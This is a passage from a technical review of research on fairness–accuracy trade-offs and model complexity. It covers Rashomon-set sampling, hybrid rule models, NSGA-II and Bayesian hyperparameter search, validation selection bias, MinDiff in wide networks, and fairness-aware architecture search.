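In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) do not limit the model class. They count any assignment of "yes" or "no" to N people as a model, which gives 2^N models. They begin with an estimate of each person's chance p of a positive outcome. Reversing the most accurate prediction for one person adds |2p − 1|/N to the expected error. If the expected error for 1,000 people may rise by half a percentage point, a model can reverse 25 predictions for people with p = 0.6, or 250 for people with p = 0.51.

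To reduce the demographic parity gap, the algorithm reverses the least certain approvals in the group with the higher approval rate and the least certain rejections in the other. It stops when the gap closes or the tolerance is used up. This is equivalent to moving a separate threshold for each group, so the result lies on the frontier for models of unlimited complexity. Sorting people by certainty takes most of the computing time. The method handled 184,308 patient records.

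For comparison, Dai and colleagues drew 950 models at random for each dataset and tolerance. Their sampler starts from the most accurate model and goes through the people repeatedly, reversing each person's prediction with probability one half unless the reversal would exceed the tolerance.

The fairest model had no parity gap at a tolerance below half a point on the German credit and patient data, and at slightly more than two points on Adult. Models drawn at random from the set had much larger gaps. Dai and colleagues prove that in large datasets nearly all models in the set lose about as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. But a random model's reversals fall in both groups and in both directions, so they do little to improve fairness.

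Trying several random models helped on some datasets. On the German credit data, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest 2.5% of random models had a gap at least 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. Dai and colleagues say this can be achieved by taking the fairest of 40 draws, but 40 draws have only a 64% chance of including such a model. On the patient data, random sampling helped little, and sampling from logistic regressions with varied settings worked better.

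That last comparison is closer to practice, because no developer draws models at random from all 2^N assignments. The experiments give good reason to search for fairness directly, but they are weaker evidence about how unfair an ordinary, accuracy-tuned model will be. They are also limited evidence about simple models, since many of the assignments follow no rule that anyone could write down. The gaps depend on probabilities estimated by logistic regression, although a more flexible method gave similar results.

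The direct search also affects whose predictions change. On the German data, closing the gap reversed the most accurate model's predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Random models within the same tolerance reversed them for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. Women were the smaller group, so reversing a prediction for a woman changed the gap more than reversing one for a man.

### Models that are simple for some people only

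In all of these studies, size is a property of the whole model, but some models are simple for some of the people they make predictions about and complex for others. A hybrid interpretable model uses a short list of rules for the people those rules cover and passes everyone else to a black box, meaning a model too complex to follow. One such model for COMPAS has three rules based on age and earlier crimes and sends anyone who matches none of them to a random forest.

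In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measure whether a hybrid model's rules are equally likely to decide cases from different groups. If the rules cover 70% of one group and 40% of another, the coverage disparity is 0.30. They trained hybrid models with four methods on COMPAS, Adult and a US employment survey, and compared groups by age, gender and race. Listing the full Rashomon set was not feasible, so they retrained each configuration on 1,000 random resamples of the training data and kept the models with near-best accuracy.

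Coverage was unequal in nearly every setting. In several cases the disparity approached 1, meaning that one group almost always got the rules and another almost always got the black box. On COMPAS, one method's rules generally covered African-American defendants less often than other groups. These results come from test data, unlike the ranges for scoring systems.

Disparities were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. With two groups of equal size, rules that cover 10% of people cannot produce a disparity above 0.20, while rules that cover half can produce a disparity of 1. But these are only upper limits, and the methods could have stayed well below them.

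Jabbar Zare and colleagues then capped the disparity at 5 points during training for the two methods that use exact search. Disparities on test data fell substantially, accuracy hardly changed, and the models needed few or no extra rules. On COMPAS, where the rules covered the most people, tightening the cap on the gender disparity from 25 points to 5 also reduced one method's average equal opportunity gap from about 0.25 to 0.18. In other settings, this gap shrank little or not at all.

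Near-optimal models often differed in whether they assigned a given person to the rules or the black box, and they differed about as much with the cap as without it.

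## Heuristic search over models for tabular data

Exact solvers can handle small trees, short rule lists and sparse linear models, but they cannot prove which random forest, boosted tree model or large neural network is best at a given fairness tolerance. For these larger models, researchers instead train many versions with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as a tree's maximum depth. They measure each version's error and fairness gap, then discard any version if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

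Finding a model this way proves that its combination of error, gap and size is possible. For example, a 15-node tree with an error of 0.24 and a gap of 0.05 shows that E*(0.05,15) is at most 0.24 on the data used to measure it. An empty stretch of the frontier is much weaker evidence that no model exists there, because the search may have missed one.

The increase in error due to a fairness limit is estimated by comparing the lowest errors found with and without the limit, so a poor search can make it look too large or too small. Suppose the true minimum error is 0.22 without the limit and 0.24 with it, an increase of 2 percentage points. If the search finds the first minimum but only reaches 0.26 with the limit, the estimate will be 4 points. If it stops at 0.235 without the limit but finds the second minimum, the estimate will be half a point.

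### How NSGA-II works

Most of these studies use NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002. It keeps a population of candidate models, breeds new candidates from the better ones and repeats this for a fixed number of generations. It needs only the measured values of the objectives, so it can optimize the fairness gap directly, even though that gap changes in jumps.

The analyst first describes each model as a list of settings. *How fair can we go in machine learning?* (Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas, 2021) uses five for a decision tree: the measure of split quality, the maximum depth, the minimum number of records needed to split a node, the maximum number of leaves (end points), and the weight of the positive class in training. The algorithm starts with mostly random lists, trains a tree from each, and measures the tree's error and fairness gap on records held back from training.

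Next comes non-dominated sorting. In this invented example, the population size is four, and the four current models have just produced four new ones.

| Model | Error | Gap | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1 |
| D | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2 |
| G | 0.31 | 0.06 | 2 |
| H | 0.32 | 0.13 | 3 |

No model dominates A, B, C, D or E, so they form the first class. The algorithm sets them aside and looks for non-dominated models among the rest, which gives F and G as the second class. Only H remains, so it forms the third class.

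Only four of the five models in the first class can survive. NSGA-II keeps those with the most space around them, so that the population stays spread along the frontier. It measures this space by crowding distance, which is the sum, over the objectives, of the difference between a model's two neighbours divided by the objective's range. C's neighbours, B and D, differ by 0.04 in error, where the range is 0.10, and by 0.05 in gap, where the range is 0.14, so C's distance is 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76. B has a distance of 0.80 and D has 1.20, and the two ends, A and E, rank above all three. The algorithm therefore drops C, although no other model dominates it, so an analyst should keep a record of every model trained and not just the final population.

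To choose a parent, the algorithm draws two models at random and takes the one in the better class, or the less crowded one if they are in the same class. Crossover then mixes the settings of two parents. In one version, the children lie on either side of the parents' average, so parents with limits of 40 and 100 leaves might have children with limits of 55 and 85. Another version cuts both parents' lists of settings at the same place and swaps the ends. Mutation changes a setting at random, for example raising a limit of 85 leaves to 91. The algorithm then selects the next generation from the parents and children together, as in the table.

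Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) write in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that NSGA-II works very well with two objectives but stops working well with many. To see why, suppose that in the example models A to E have 15 nodes each, while F, G and H have 7, 5 and 3. With size as a third objective, none of the eight models is dominated, so the sorting no longer distinguishes between them. A successor, NSGA-III, handles more objectives. Treating size as a limit instead of as an objective also avoids the problem.

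### Bayesian search

Genetic algorithms require training many models. Valdivia and colleagues used 50 candidates per generation for 300 generations, or about 15,000 decision trees per run. That is practical for trees but not for a model that takes an hour to train. Bayesian optimisation trains fewer models by predicting which settings are worth trying.

ParEGO is a simple multi-objective version of Bayesian optimization. It starts with a small set of trained models and rescales each objective to between 0 and 1. In each round it draws random weights and combines the objectives into one score using the weighted Tchebycheff method, adding a small multiple of the weighted sum to break ties.

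For example, three models might have rescaled errors and gaps of (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With weights of 0.5 each and a tie-breaking multiple of 0.05, their scores are 0.48, 0.27 and 0.48, so the second model is best. With a weight of 0.9 on error and 0.1 on the gap, the first model is best. Drawing new weights in each round moves the search along the frontier.

ParEGO then fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It picks the settings with the largest expected improvement over the best (lowest) score so far. If the best score is 0.27, settings with a predicted score of 0.28 and almost no uncertainty have an expected improvement close to zero. Settings with a predicted score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10 have an expected improvement of nearly 0.03, because they might turn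 out much better than predicted. ParEGO trains a model with the chosen settings, adds the result to its records and starts the next round.

Other methods fit a separate surrogate for each objective and choose the settings with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. According to Karl and colleagues, genetic algorithms usually have to train more models than Bayesian methods but more easily handle awkward combinations of settings, such as when one setting matters only if another has a certain value.

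### Larger trees at smaller gaps

Valdivia and colleagues searched for decision trees and logistic regressions on five datasets. For logistic regression, the search varied the iteration limit, the stopping tolerance, the type and strength of the coefficient penalty, and the class weight. The two objectives were the gap in false positive rates between groups and an error equal to one minus the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates. A model with rates of 0.9 and 0.4 has a geometric mean of 0.6 and an error of 0.4. A model that gives everybody the same prediction has an error of 1, so this measure penalizes trivial models more than the misclassification rate does.

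The table shows averages over ten runs for the positions with the lowest, median and highest error on the frontier of trees. Error and gap come from test data that the search had not used. The two COMPAS datasets cover any new offence and violent offences, respectively.

| Dataset | Lowest error: error, gap, leaves | Median: error, gap, leaves | Highest error: error, gap, leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
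| Adult | 0.182, 0.072, 96 | 0.222, 0.046, 352 | 0.358, 0.008, 946 |
| German | 0.324, 0.170, 22 | 0.355, 0.113, 34 | 0.432, 0.026, 48 |
| COMPAS | 0.337, 0.129, 51 | 0.362, 0.070, 238 | 0.409, 0.030, 467 |
| COMPAS, violent | 0.332, 0.103, 35 | 0.374, 0.055, 110 | 0.503, 0.018, 210 |

Most of the analysis excludes the fifth dataset, on promotion exams for 118 firefighters, because some trees were perfectly accurate on it.

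On Adult and COMPAS, the fairest trees had more than nine times as many leaves as the most accurate ones. Valdivia and colleagues conclude that fairness requires a finer division of the data. If so, limiting tree size would increase the accuracy lost for a given gain in fairness, but the experiment can't establish this. Tree size was not an objective, and the search favored the smaller of two trees only when their errors and gaps were identical, so it did little to steer toward small fair trees. The random starting trees also had leaf limits spread evenly from 1 up to the size of an unrestricted tree, so few of them were small.

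Chance is another possible explanation, because a search that tries many large trees is likely to find some whose gap happens to be near zero on the validation data, which it uses to compare candidates. The fairest COMPAS trees had an average gap of 0.003 on the validation data and 0.030 on the test data. The exact solver DPF found depth-2 trees with small demographic parity gaps, but that is a different measure, and such trees may be less accurate than the large ones. Valdivia and colleagues propose adding tree size as a third objective in future work.

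At equal accuracy, their models' fairness gaps on the two COMPAS datasets were 33% and 29% smaller than those of the commercial COMPAS score (0.099 against 0.148, and 0.099 against 0.139). They report improvements of 67% and 71%, but those figures are the shares of the gap that remained. The same mistake affects their comparison of the two model types. Between the most accurate models and fairer ones further along the frontier, the gap fell by 29% to 84% for logistic regression and by 19% to 47% for trees, so trees did not gain more fairness in relative terms.

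Trees still look better at small gaps. On COMPAS, the median logistic regression had an error of 0.419 and a gap of 0.060, while a tree further along its own frontier had an error of 0.391 and a gap of 0.046. Valdivia and colleagues explain that logistic regression cannot divide people as finely as a large tree can. These trees have hundreds of leaves, though, so they are not simple models.

### How selection makes gaps look smaller

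Before Valdivia and colleagues, Pfisterer, Coors and colleagues (2019) built a similar search system, described in *Multi-Objective Automatic Machine Learning with AutoxgboostMC*. It uses ParEGO to tune boosted trees for several objectives. Users can choose from measures of fairness, robustness and interpretability. The interpretability measures are the share of features used, the strength of interactions between features, and the number of straight segments needed to approximate each feature's effect.

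AutoxgboostMC saves computing time by reusing each trained model. A boosted model is a sequence of small trees, so the system tests it with only the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of them, and with different cut-offs for a positive prediction. One training run can therefore add several points to the frontier. Users can also look at an early frontier and restrict the weights to the part that interests them.

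The published example predicts income and optimises only two objectives, the misclassification rate and the difference in F1 score between men and women. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of positive predictions that are correct. Pfisterer and colleagues discuss interpretability as a possible third criterion but do not give a frontier for all three. After 120 rounds of search, some of the models compared as follows.

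| Tuned for | Validation: error, gap | Test: error, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.125, not reported | 0.165, 0.038 |
| Error and gap | 0.129, 0.020 | 0.131, 0.064 |
| Error and gap | 0.130, 0.002 | 0.130, 0.080 |
| Error and gap | 0.131, 0.001 | 0.159, 0.059 |
| Error and gap | 0.135, 0.000 | 0.142, 0.096 |
| Error and gap | 0.238, 0.000 | 0.244, 0.000 |

On the validation data, improving fairness appeared to add almost no error. On the test data, the model tuned only for error had a smaller gap than ten of the eleven models on the frontier. The exception, in the last row, has an error close to the 24% share of high earners in the Adult data, so if the example uses those data, this model probably predicts a low income for everyone. Only five of the eleven models were still non-dominated on the test data.

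Selection alone can produce this pattern. Suppose 50 models all have a true gap of 0.05, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.03. The chance that at least one model has a measured gap within 0.005 of zero is about 80%. A search for the smallest measured gap would then select such a model, but its gap on new people would still be about 0.05. Measurements on the same validation records are not independent, which weakens the effect, but a long search compares thousands of models, which strengthens it.

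A small validation set makes this problem worse. The German credit data has 1,000 records, and the splits that Valdivia and colleagues used leave about 188 for validation. The gap in false positive rates depends only on the roughly 130 of those that have the negative outcome.

Karl and colleagues note that most models on a noisy frontier were lucky in their evaluation, which makes the whole frontier too optimistic. The basic protection is to split the records into three parts, one each for training, choosing models and calculating the reported figures. Repeating the whole procedure on several splits makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Confidence intervals can then show how much uncertainty is left.

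### Complexity as an objective

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, optimised complexity directly, but without any fairness objective. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other three objectives were:

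- the share of available features that the model uses
- the share of feature pairs that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other
- the share of features with a non-monotone effect, such as a risk that first rises and then falls with age.

Ordinary hyperparameters control these properties only indirectly. Schneider and colleagues therefore added the choice of features to the encoding and sorted the chosen features into groups. Features can interact only within a group, and the features in each group are either restricted to monotone effects or unrestricted. Crossover copies whole groups from one parent to the other, and mutation moves single features between groups. Their algorithm, EAGGA, otherwise closely follows NSGA-II.

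In one example, the task was to predict days with high ozone levels from 72 features. A boosted tree model tuned only for accuracy used all 72 and had a test AUC of 0.915. EAGGA found a model with an AUC of 0.906 that used 31 features, and another with an AUC of 0.878 that used five, with no interactions and only one non-monotone effect. A model with a single feature had an AUC of 0.802. Most of the complexity was therefore unnecessary for these data, since cutting 72 features to five lowered AUC by only about 4 points. However, at least three of the 16 models listed were dominated on the test set by others in the list.

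Schneider and colleagues also show how much a frontier depends on the encoding. They compared EAGGA with ParEGO on 20 datasets, using ten random seeds and running each search for eight hours. Both tuned the same type of boosted trees, but ParEGO could change only the ordinary hyperparameters. EAGGA's frontiers usually had the same or a larger hypervolume, and ParEGO did better only on some datasets with few features. Anyone who saw only ParEGO's frontier would have overestimated how much accuracy a simpler model loses. A random search with EAGGA's encoding and starting population also did comparatively poorly, so the encoding was not enough on its own.

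### Disparity in explanations

Two studies from 2026 optimise accuracy, fairness and a third objective that they associate with explainability. This third objective is a second kind of fairness and is unrelated to model size.

*GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. It averages the two sets of contributions, changes the person's record slightly by adding noise or masking features, and computes the contributions again. The total change Δ gives a stability score of 1/(1 + Δ). If one feature's contribution moves from 0.5 to 0.4 and another's from 0.3 to 0.5, Δ is 0.3 and the score is 0.77. The GESD measure is the difference between two groups' average scores.

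GESD does not measure model complexity. A network with a million parameters can have a GESD of zero, while a three-node tree can have a large one if many members of one group lie close to its cut-offs. GESD can also be zero when a model's explanations are equally unstable for everyone. In the experiments, NSGA-II varied the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the cut-off for a positive prediction, but the network always had two hidden layers, so the results do not show what would be lost by using a simpler model.

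The table compares the model chosen from the NSGA-II frontier with reweighing, which trains a logistic regression after giving some records more weight. The Math and Portuguese datasets cover school performance. The values are AUC, the demographic parity gap and GESD.

| Dataset | NSGA-II | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.72, 0.12, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.24, 0.01 |
| Portuguese | 0.94, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.01 |
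| Math | 0.91, 0.16, 0.004 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.002 |
| Recidivism | 0.99, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.007 |

Popoola and Sheppard write that their method outperforms the others on the usual fairness measures, but it had the smallest demographic parity gap only on the German data. On the Math data, reweighing, a simple method, produced a model that was better on all three objectives than the one chosen from the frontier. The comparison mixes neural networks with logistic regression, so part of the difference may come from the type of model.

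*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) extends the measure to combinations of attributes such as race and gender. MESD gives most weight to comparisons that involve the groups with the least stable explanations, and it pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. All methods in the study use the same network, which makes the comparison cleaner. On Adult, with eight groups, the chosen model had an AUC of 0.906, a demographic parity gap of 0.127 and an MESD of 0.0006, compared with 0.900, 0.305 and 0.0012 for an ordinary network. On German credit, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.765 and 0.768, and the gap fell from 0.315 to 0.187. On the recidivism data, both models had an AUC of 0.998, and the gap fell from 0.260 to 0.055.

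Across three datasets with five test splits each, the chosen model was non-dominated in 12 of 15 cases, compared with 8 for adversarial training, the best of the four rivals. But in both studies the published procedure scores every candidate on the test data during the search, although the MESD paper also mentions a validation set for AUC. If the reported figures come from the same test data, they have the same optimistic bias as the validation gaps from AutoxgboostMC, and no unused data remain for detecting it. The differences in MESD are also small and noisy. On the recidivism data, the ordinary network's average MESD was 0.0156, with a standard deviation of 0.0293.

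### Two-objective search in 2026

d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, use NSGA-II to tune random forests for accuracy and demographic parity. Besides five hyperparameters, the search chooses what share of the group labels in the training data to flip, from 10% to 100%. Flipping half of them at random makes the label useless to the model. Flipping all of them reverses whatever the model would have learned about group membership, so that it treats members of each group as if they belonged to the other.

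Each run used a population of 50 for 25 generations and took about ten minutes. d'Alosio and colleagues repeated it 20 times with different splits of the data. The table compares test error and the demographic parity gap for FairRF, random search over the same settings, and a tuned random forest trained on unaltered data.

| Dataset and groups | FairRF | Random search | Tuned forest |
|---|---|---|---|
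| Adult, sex | 0.144, 0.164 | 0.158, 0.180 | 0.159, 0.191 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.332, 0.088 | 0.342, 0.124 | 0.351, 0.170 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.329, 0.150 | 0.347, 0.152 | 0.351, 0.150 |
| German, sex | 0.251, 0.046 | 0.253, 0.057 | 0.246, 0.061 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.099, 0.183 | 0.105, 0.199 | 0.098, 0.196 |

Error hardly rose in any of these cases, and in three of them it fell. Random search alone achieved more than half of the reduction in the gap between men and women on COMPAS. Karl and colleagues recommend random search as a baseline because it is often surprisingly competitive. It should return every non-dominated model it finds, but it is unclear from the FairRF paper whether the random search there did.

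The figures for FairRF are averages over all the models on each run's frontier, so they do not describe any single usable model or show how fair the fairest models are. Random forests may therefore be able to achieve a smaller gap on Adult than the reported 0.164.

FairRF had mixed results against established methods for reducing bias. When d'Alosio and colleagues pooled the models from all methods and paired demographic parity with measures of predictive performance, reweighing with logistic regression did best. When they used the average of the differences in true and false positive rates as the fairness measure, a method that adjusts a random forest's predictions after training did best. FairRF was more consistent across measures, and it outperformed a specialised method for intersecting groups. Its frontiers don't show how much accuracy or fairness is lost by using simpler models, because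 the number and depth of the trees were settings rather than objectives.

The search budget also affects the frontier. In the experiments by Valdivia and colleagues, the trees reached small gaps within the first 100 generations, but their errors kept falling slowly until near the end of the 300-generation run. Stopping early would have made fair trees look less accurate than they can be. An analyst can check for this by doubling the budget and seeing whether the frontier moves.

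Two runs with the same budget but different random seeds can find different models. Pooling the models from all runs and removing the dominated ones gives an estimate of the lowest attainable error, while the spread between runs shows what a single run is likely to find. Valdivia and colleagues found compact frontiers on Adult and widely scattered ones on German credit, but each seed also changed the data split. Separating the two sources of variation requires repeating the search with different seeds on a fixed split.

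## Experiments on the size of neural networks

Studies of neural networks vary model size deliberately, whereas most of the heuristic searches above left it uncontrolled. Researchers train networks of different widths, search over whole architectures, or shrink a network after training. Each result is the error that one training method achieved at a given size. This error may be higher than the lowest that networks of that size can reach, which is the quantity in Than's theorem on limited model classes.

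### Training at different widths

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer or, in image networks, the number of channels. A wide enough network can fit every training example, and the smallest width that does this is called the interpolation threshold. Test error often rises as width approaches the threshold and then falls again beyond it, a pattern called double descent. Developers who care only about accuracy can therefore usually choose a very wide network.

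Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested whether this still works when training includes a fairness penalty. They used MinDiff, the main method for fair training in the toolkit of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. MinDiff minimises

L = L_P + λ·L_M,

where L_P is the ordinary prediction loss. L_M is the distance between the scores that the network gives to positive examples in one group and those it gives to positive examples in the other. The aim is equal opportunity, and the method is a weighted sum with λ as the weight.

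One dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the groups are the two backgrounds, water and land. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background but fail on the exceptions. Veldanda and colleagues passed each image through a fixed, pre-trained network, used a random matrix to turn the output into between 10 and 10,000 features, and trained a logistic regression on those features. They treated the number of features as the width.

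The other dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the groups are men and women. Only 15% of the people are blond, and 6% of those are men. Veldanda and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CelebA, with between 1 and 64 channels in its first block and proportionally more in later blocks. The interpolation threshold was at 400 features on Waterbirds and 11 channels on CelebA.

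On Waterbirds, a larger λ substantially reduced the gap in networks below the threshold and slightly lowered accuracy. Above the threshold, it changed neither the error nor the gap. The table gives average test results for CelebA, in percent and percentage points.

| Width | Without MinDiff: error, gap | MinDiff, λ = 1.5: error, gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.74, 48.8 | 5.47, 37.1 |
| 9 | 5.31, 44.8 | 5.52, 42.4 |
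| 13 | 5.52, 42.8 | 5.67, 43.1 |
| 19 | 5.36, 44.0 | 5.45, 41.3 |
| 64 | 4.99, 42.5 | 5.40, 41.6 |

At width 5, MinDiff reduced the gap by almost 12 points and added 0.7 points of error. At width 64, it reduced the gap by about 1 point, which is within the uncertainty, and added 0.4 points of error. The gaps are very large in every case, but they barely affect the error rate because blond men make up about 0.9% of the images, so misclassifying half of them adds less than half a point.

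On CelebA, the network with width 5 had a lower error than the one with width 64 when both were trained without MinDiff. This contradicts the claim by Veldanda and colleagues that, without MinDiff, networks above the threshold always have lower error than those below it.

### Why the penalty stops acting

A network that fits its training data perfectly scores every blond man and woman in that data as blond. The two groups' scores are then identical, L_M is zero, and the penalty no longer changes the network's weights. On CelebA, a wide network's training loss and training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps. On new photographs, wide networks still missed far more blond men than blond women. A narrow network cannot memorise the training set, so it keeps making more mistakes there on blond men than on blond women, which leaves a gap for the penalty to reduce.

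Any penalty based on differences in errors also vanishes once a network has memorised its training data. Demographic parity is an exception because it compares predictions, whether or not they are correct. A network that had memorised the bank's records from the first example would still have a demographic parity gap of 0.20, so the penalty would keep acting.

Such a penalty may still fail in wide networks. Veldanda and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues in which several penalties were ineffective in large networks. One of these was for disparate impact, which also concerns rates of positive predictions. One possible reason is that a large network can change its predictions for particular training examples without changing them for other people.

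If the trouble starts when the training loss reaches zero, keeping the loss above zero should help. Veldanda and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- Early stopping ends training once the loss on validation data starts to rise.
- Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which makes a perfect fit harder to reach.
- Flooding replaces L_P with |L_P − b| + b for a small number b. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.07 counts as 0.13, so training pushes the loss back up towards 0.1.

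To compare networks at the same gap, they used validation data to choose separate cut-offs for men and women that minimized error while keeping the gap within 10 points. The table gives the resulting test error on CelebA, in percent.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff with weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
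| MinDiff with early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff with flooding, b = 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

Subtracting the errors without a fairness limit (4.74, 5.36 and 4.99) from those in the top row gives an estimate of the error that fairness adds at each width. The difference is 1.18 points at width 5, 1.15 at width 19 and 0.77 at width 64. On these figures, fairness adds the least error to the widest network. However, the test set contains only about 180 blond men, so each one changes the men's rate by more than half a point.

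With flooding, the widest network met the fairness limit with an error of 4.67, lower than the 4.99 it reached with neither flooding nor the limit. A fairness limit cannot lower the minimum achievable error, so the unregularised network was not the best available at that width. Using it as the baseline would make the fairness limit appear to reduce error.

MinDiff without regularisation was no better than separate cut-offs alone at any of these widths. With early stopping at width 64, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45 to 4.70. Without early stopping, the same change raised it from 5.88 to 6.07. This supports the proposed mechanism, because a stronger penalty helped only when training stopped before a perfect fit. The main comparison does not include regularised networks trained without MinDiff, so it can't show how much regularisation alone would have achieved.

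Training details strongly affected the results. Early stopping worked on CelebA when the stopping rule tracked the prediction loss, but when it tracked the total loss, which includes the fairness term, the error at width 64 was 6.80. Flooding worked best for wide networks on CelebA but did little on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay worked best. Smaller training batches helped only near the threshold.

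Veldanda and colleagues conclude from a plot of all the widths that, with plain MinDiff, a network below the threshold had the lowest error on CelebA at the 10-point limit. In their tables, however, width 5, which is below the threshold, did worse than width 64. With regularisation, the widest network was clearly ahead.

### When more capacity made a constraint easier to meet

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They set a limit on unfairness and let the training method find the weight for itself. Each constraint has a multiplier, which starts at zero. The method trains a network on the loss plus the weighted constraints, measures how far each constraint is from its limit, and updates the multiplier:

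new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × violation).

Training increases a constraint's weight when it is violated and reduces it when it is satisfied. Networks trained this way can repeatedly move between violating and meeting the limit. In one run, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations after accuracy had settled. A standard remedy is to pick one of the successive networks at random for each prediction, which requires storing them all and makes decisions harder to explain.

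Elenter and colleagues prove that richer networks reduce the problem. Let ν be the largest distance between any function in a broad, convex class and the closest function that the network can represent. Adding units makes ν smaller. Their theorem bounds the difference between the constraint values of a network trained with the best multipliers and those of the ideal solution in the broad class. With the other quantities fixed, the bound is proportional to √ν. It is looser for stricter constraints, which have larger multipliers.

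The experiment used the COMPAS data and a two-layer network with 64 hidden units. The constraint was a form of counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay nearly the same when only the person's recorded gender or race changes. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as capacity grew.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Elenter and colleagues constrain predictions, so their constraint still applies when the model fits the outcomes perfectly. Their multipliers also keep growing while a constraint is violated, whereas λ in MinDiff is fixed. Their theorem concerns average losses over the whole population, so it leaves out the error from learning on a finite sample, which is where the problem with MinDiff arises.

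The experiment varied capacity by compressing the inputs into fewer dimensions with a random linear map, while keeping the network's width fixed. Such a map mixes gender and race with the other features, so the network has to separate them again before it can ignore them. This may partly explain why the low-capacity networks violated the constraint more. With the original inputs, a network of any size could satisfy this constraint exactly by giving gender and race zero weight. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's claim about constraint violation, but it does not show how much accuracy small networks lose when the gap between groups is limited.

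### Searching over architectures

Besides a network's width, architecture search varies the types of layers and how they fit together. In *The Larger The Fairer?*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) observed that, among existing image networks, larger ones tended to have smaller accuracy gaps between light and dark skin when diagnosing skin lesions. Because phones and small medical devices need small networks, the researchers built FaHaNa, a system that searches for networks that are both small and fair.

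In each of 500 rounds, a controller proposes a network by choosing the type of each block, its numbers of channels and its filter sizes. The system estimates how long the network would take to run on the target device. If it is too slow, the reward is −1 and the system skips the training. Otherwise it trains the network and calculates

R = α·A − β·U,

where A is overall accuracy and U is the sum, over groups, of the distance between the group's accuracy and A. A network below the minimum accuracy also gets −1. Reinforcement learning then makes the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. Sheng and colleagues set α and β to 1. With two groups, A lies between the two accuracies, so U is simply the gap between them. A network with an accuracy of 0.813 and a gap of 0.197 gets a reward of 0.616.

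To save time, FaHaNa freezes the early layers of the network, which mostly extract features common to images of light and dark skin. To choose these layers, it runs images from both groups through a pre-trained network and measures how much the features differ between the groups at each layer. It then freezes every layer before the first one where the difference exceeds half of the maximum. Freezing reduced the number of possible designs from 10¹⁹ to 10⁹ and the search time from 177 hours to 66, or from 105 to 57 with a stricter time limit.

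The reward does not include the number of parameters. After the search, Sheng and colleagues plotted the number of parameters against the reward, and accuracy against the gap, to draw frontiers from the networks the search had visited.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Accuracy on dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaHaNa-Small | 0.42 | 81.3% | 61.7% | 0.197 |
| MnasNet 0.5 | 0.94 | 78.1% | 33.3% | 0.452 |
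| MobileNetV2 | 2.23 | 81.1% | 58.0% | 0.233 |
| MobileNetV3, large | 4.21 | 79.6% | 34.6% | 0.454 |
| FaHaNa-Fair | 5.50 | 84.1% | 66.7% | 0.176 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.18 | 83.1% | 61.7% | 0.216 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 | 83.8% | 65.4% | 0.186 |

Sheng and colleagues report accuracy, fairness gap and parameter count for 12 networks. Only the two FaHaNa networks and ProxylessNAS are non-dominated on all three objectives. ProxylessNAS has a gap of 0.267 and stays on the frontier only because it has about 100,000 fewer parameters than FaHaNa-Fair. Size alone predicts the gap poorly, since the large MobileNetV3 has ten times as many parameters as FaHaNa-Small and more than twice the gap.

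The differences at the top of the table are very uncertain. Every reported accuracy on dark skin is a multiple of 1/81, which suggests that the test set had only 81 such images. FaHaNa-Small classified 50 of them correctly and MobileNetV2 classified 47, so the reported 15% improvement in fairness comes from three images. FaHaNa-Fair beat ResNet-50 by one image. An accuracy of 60% measured on 81 images has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points. The gap between these networks and MnasNet 0.5, which classified 27 correctly, is much too large to be chance.

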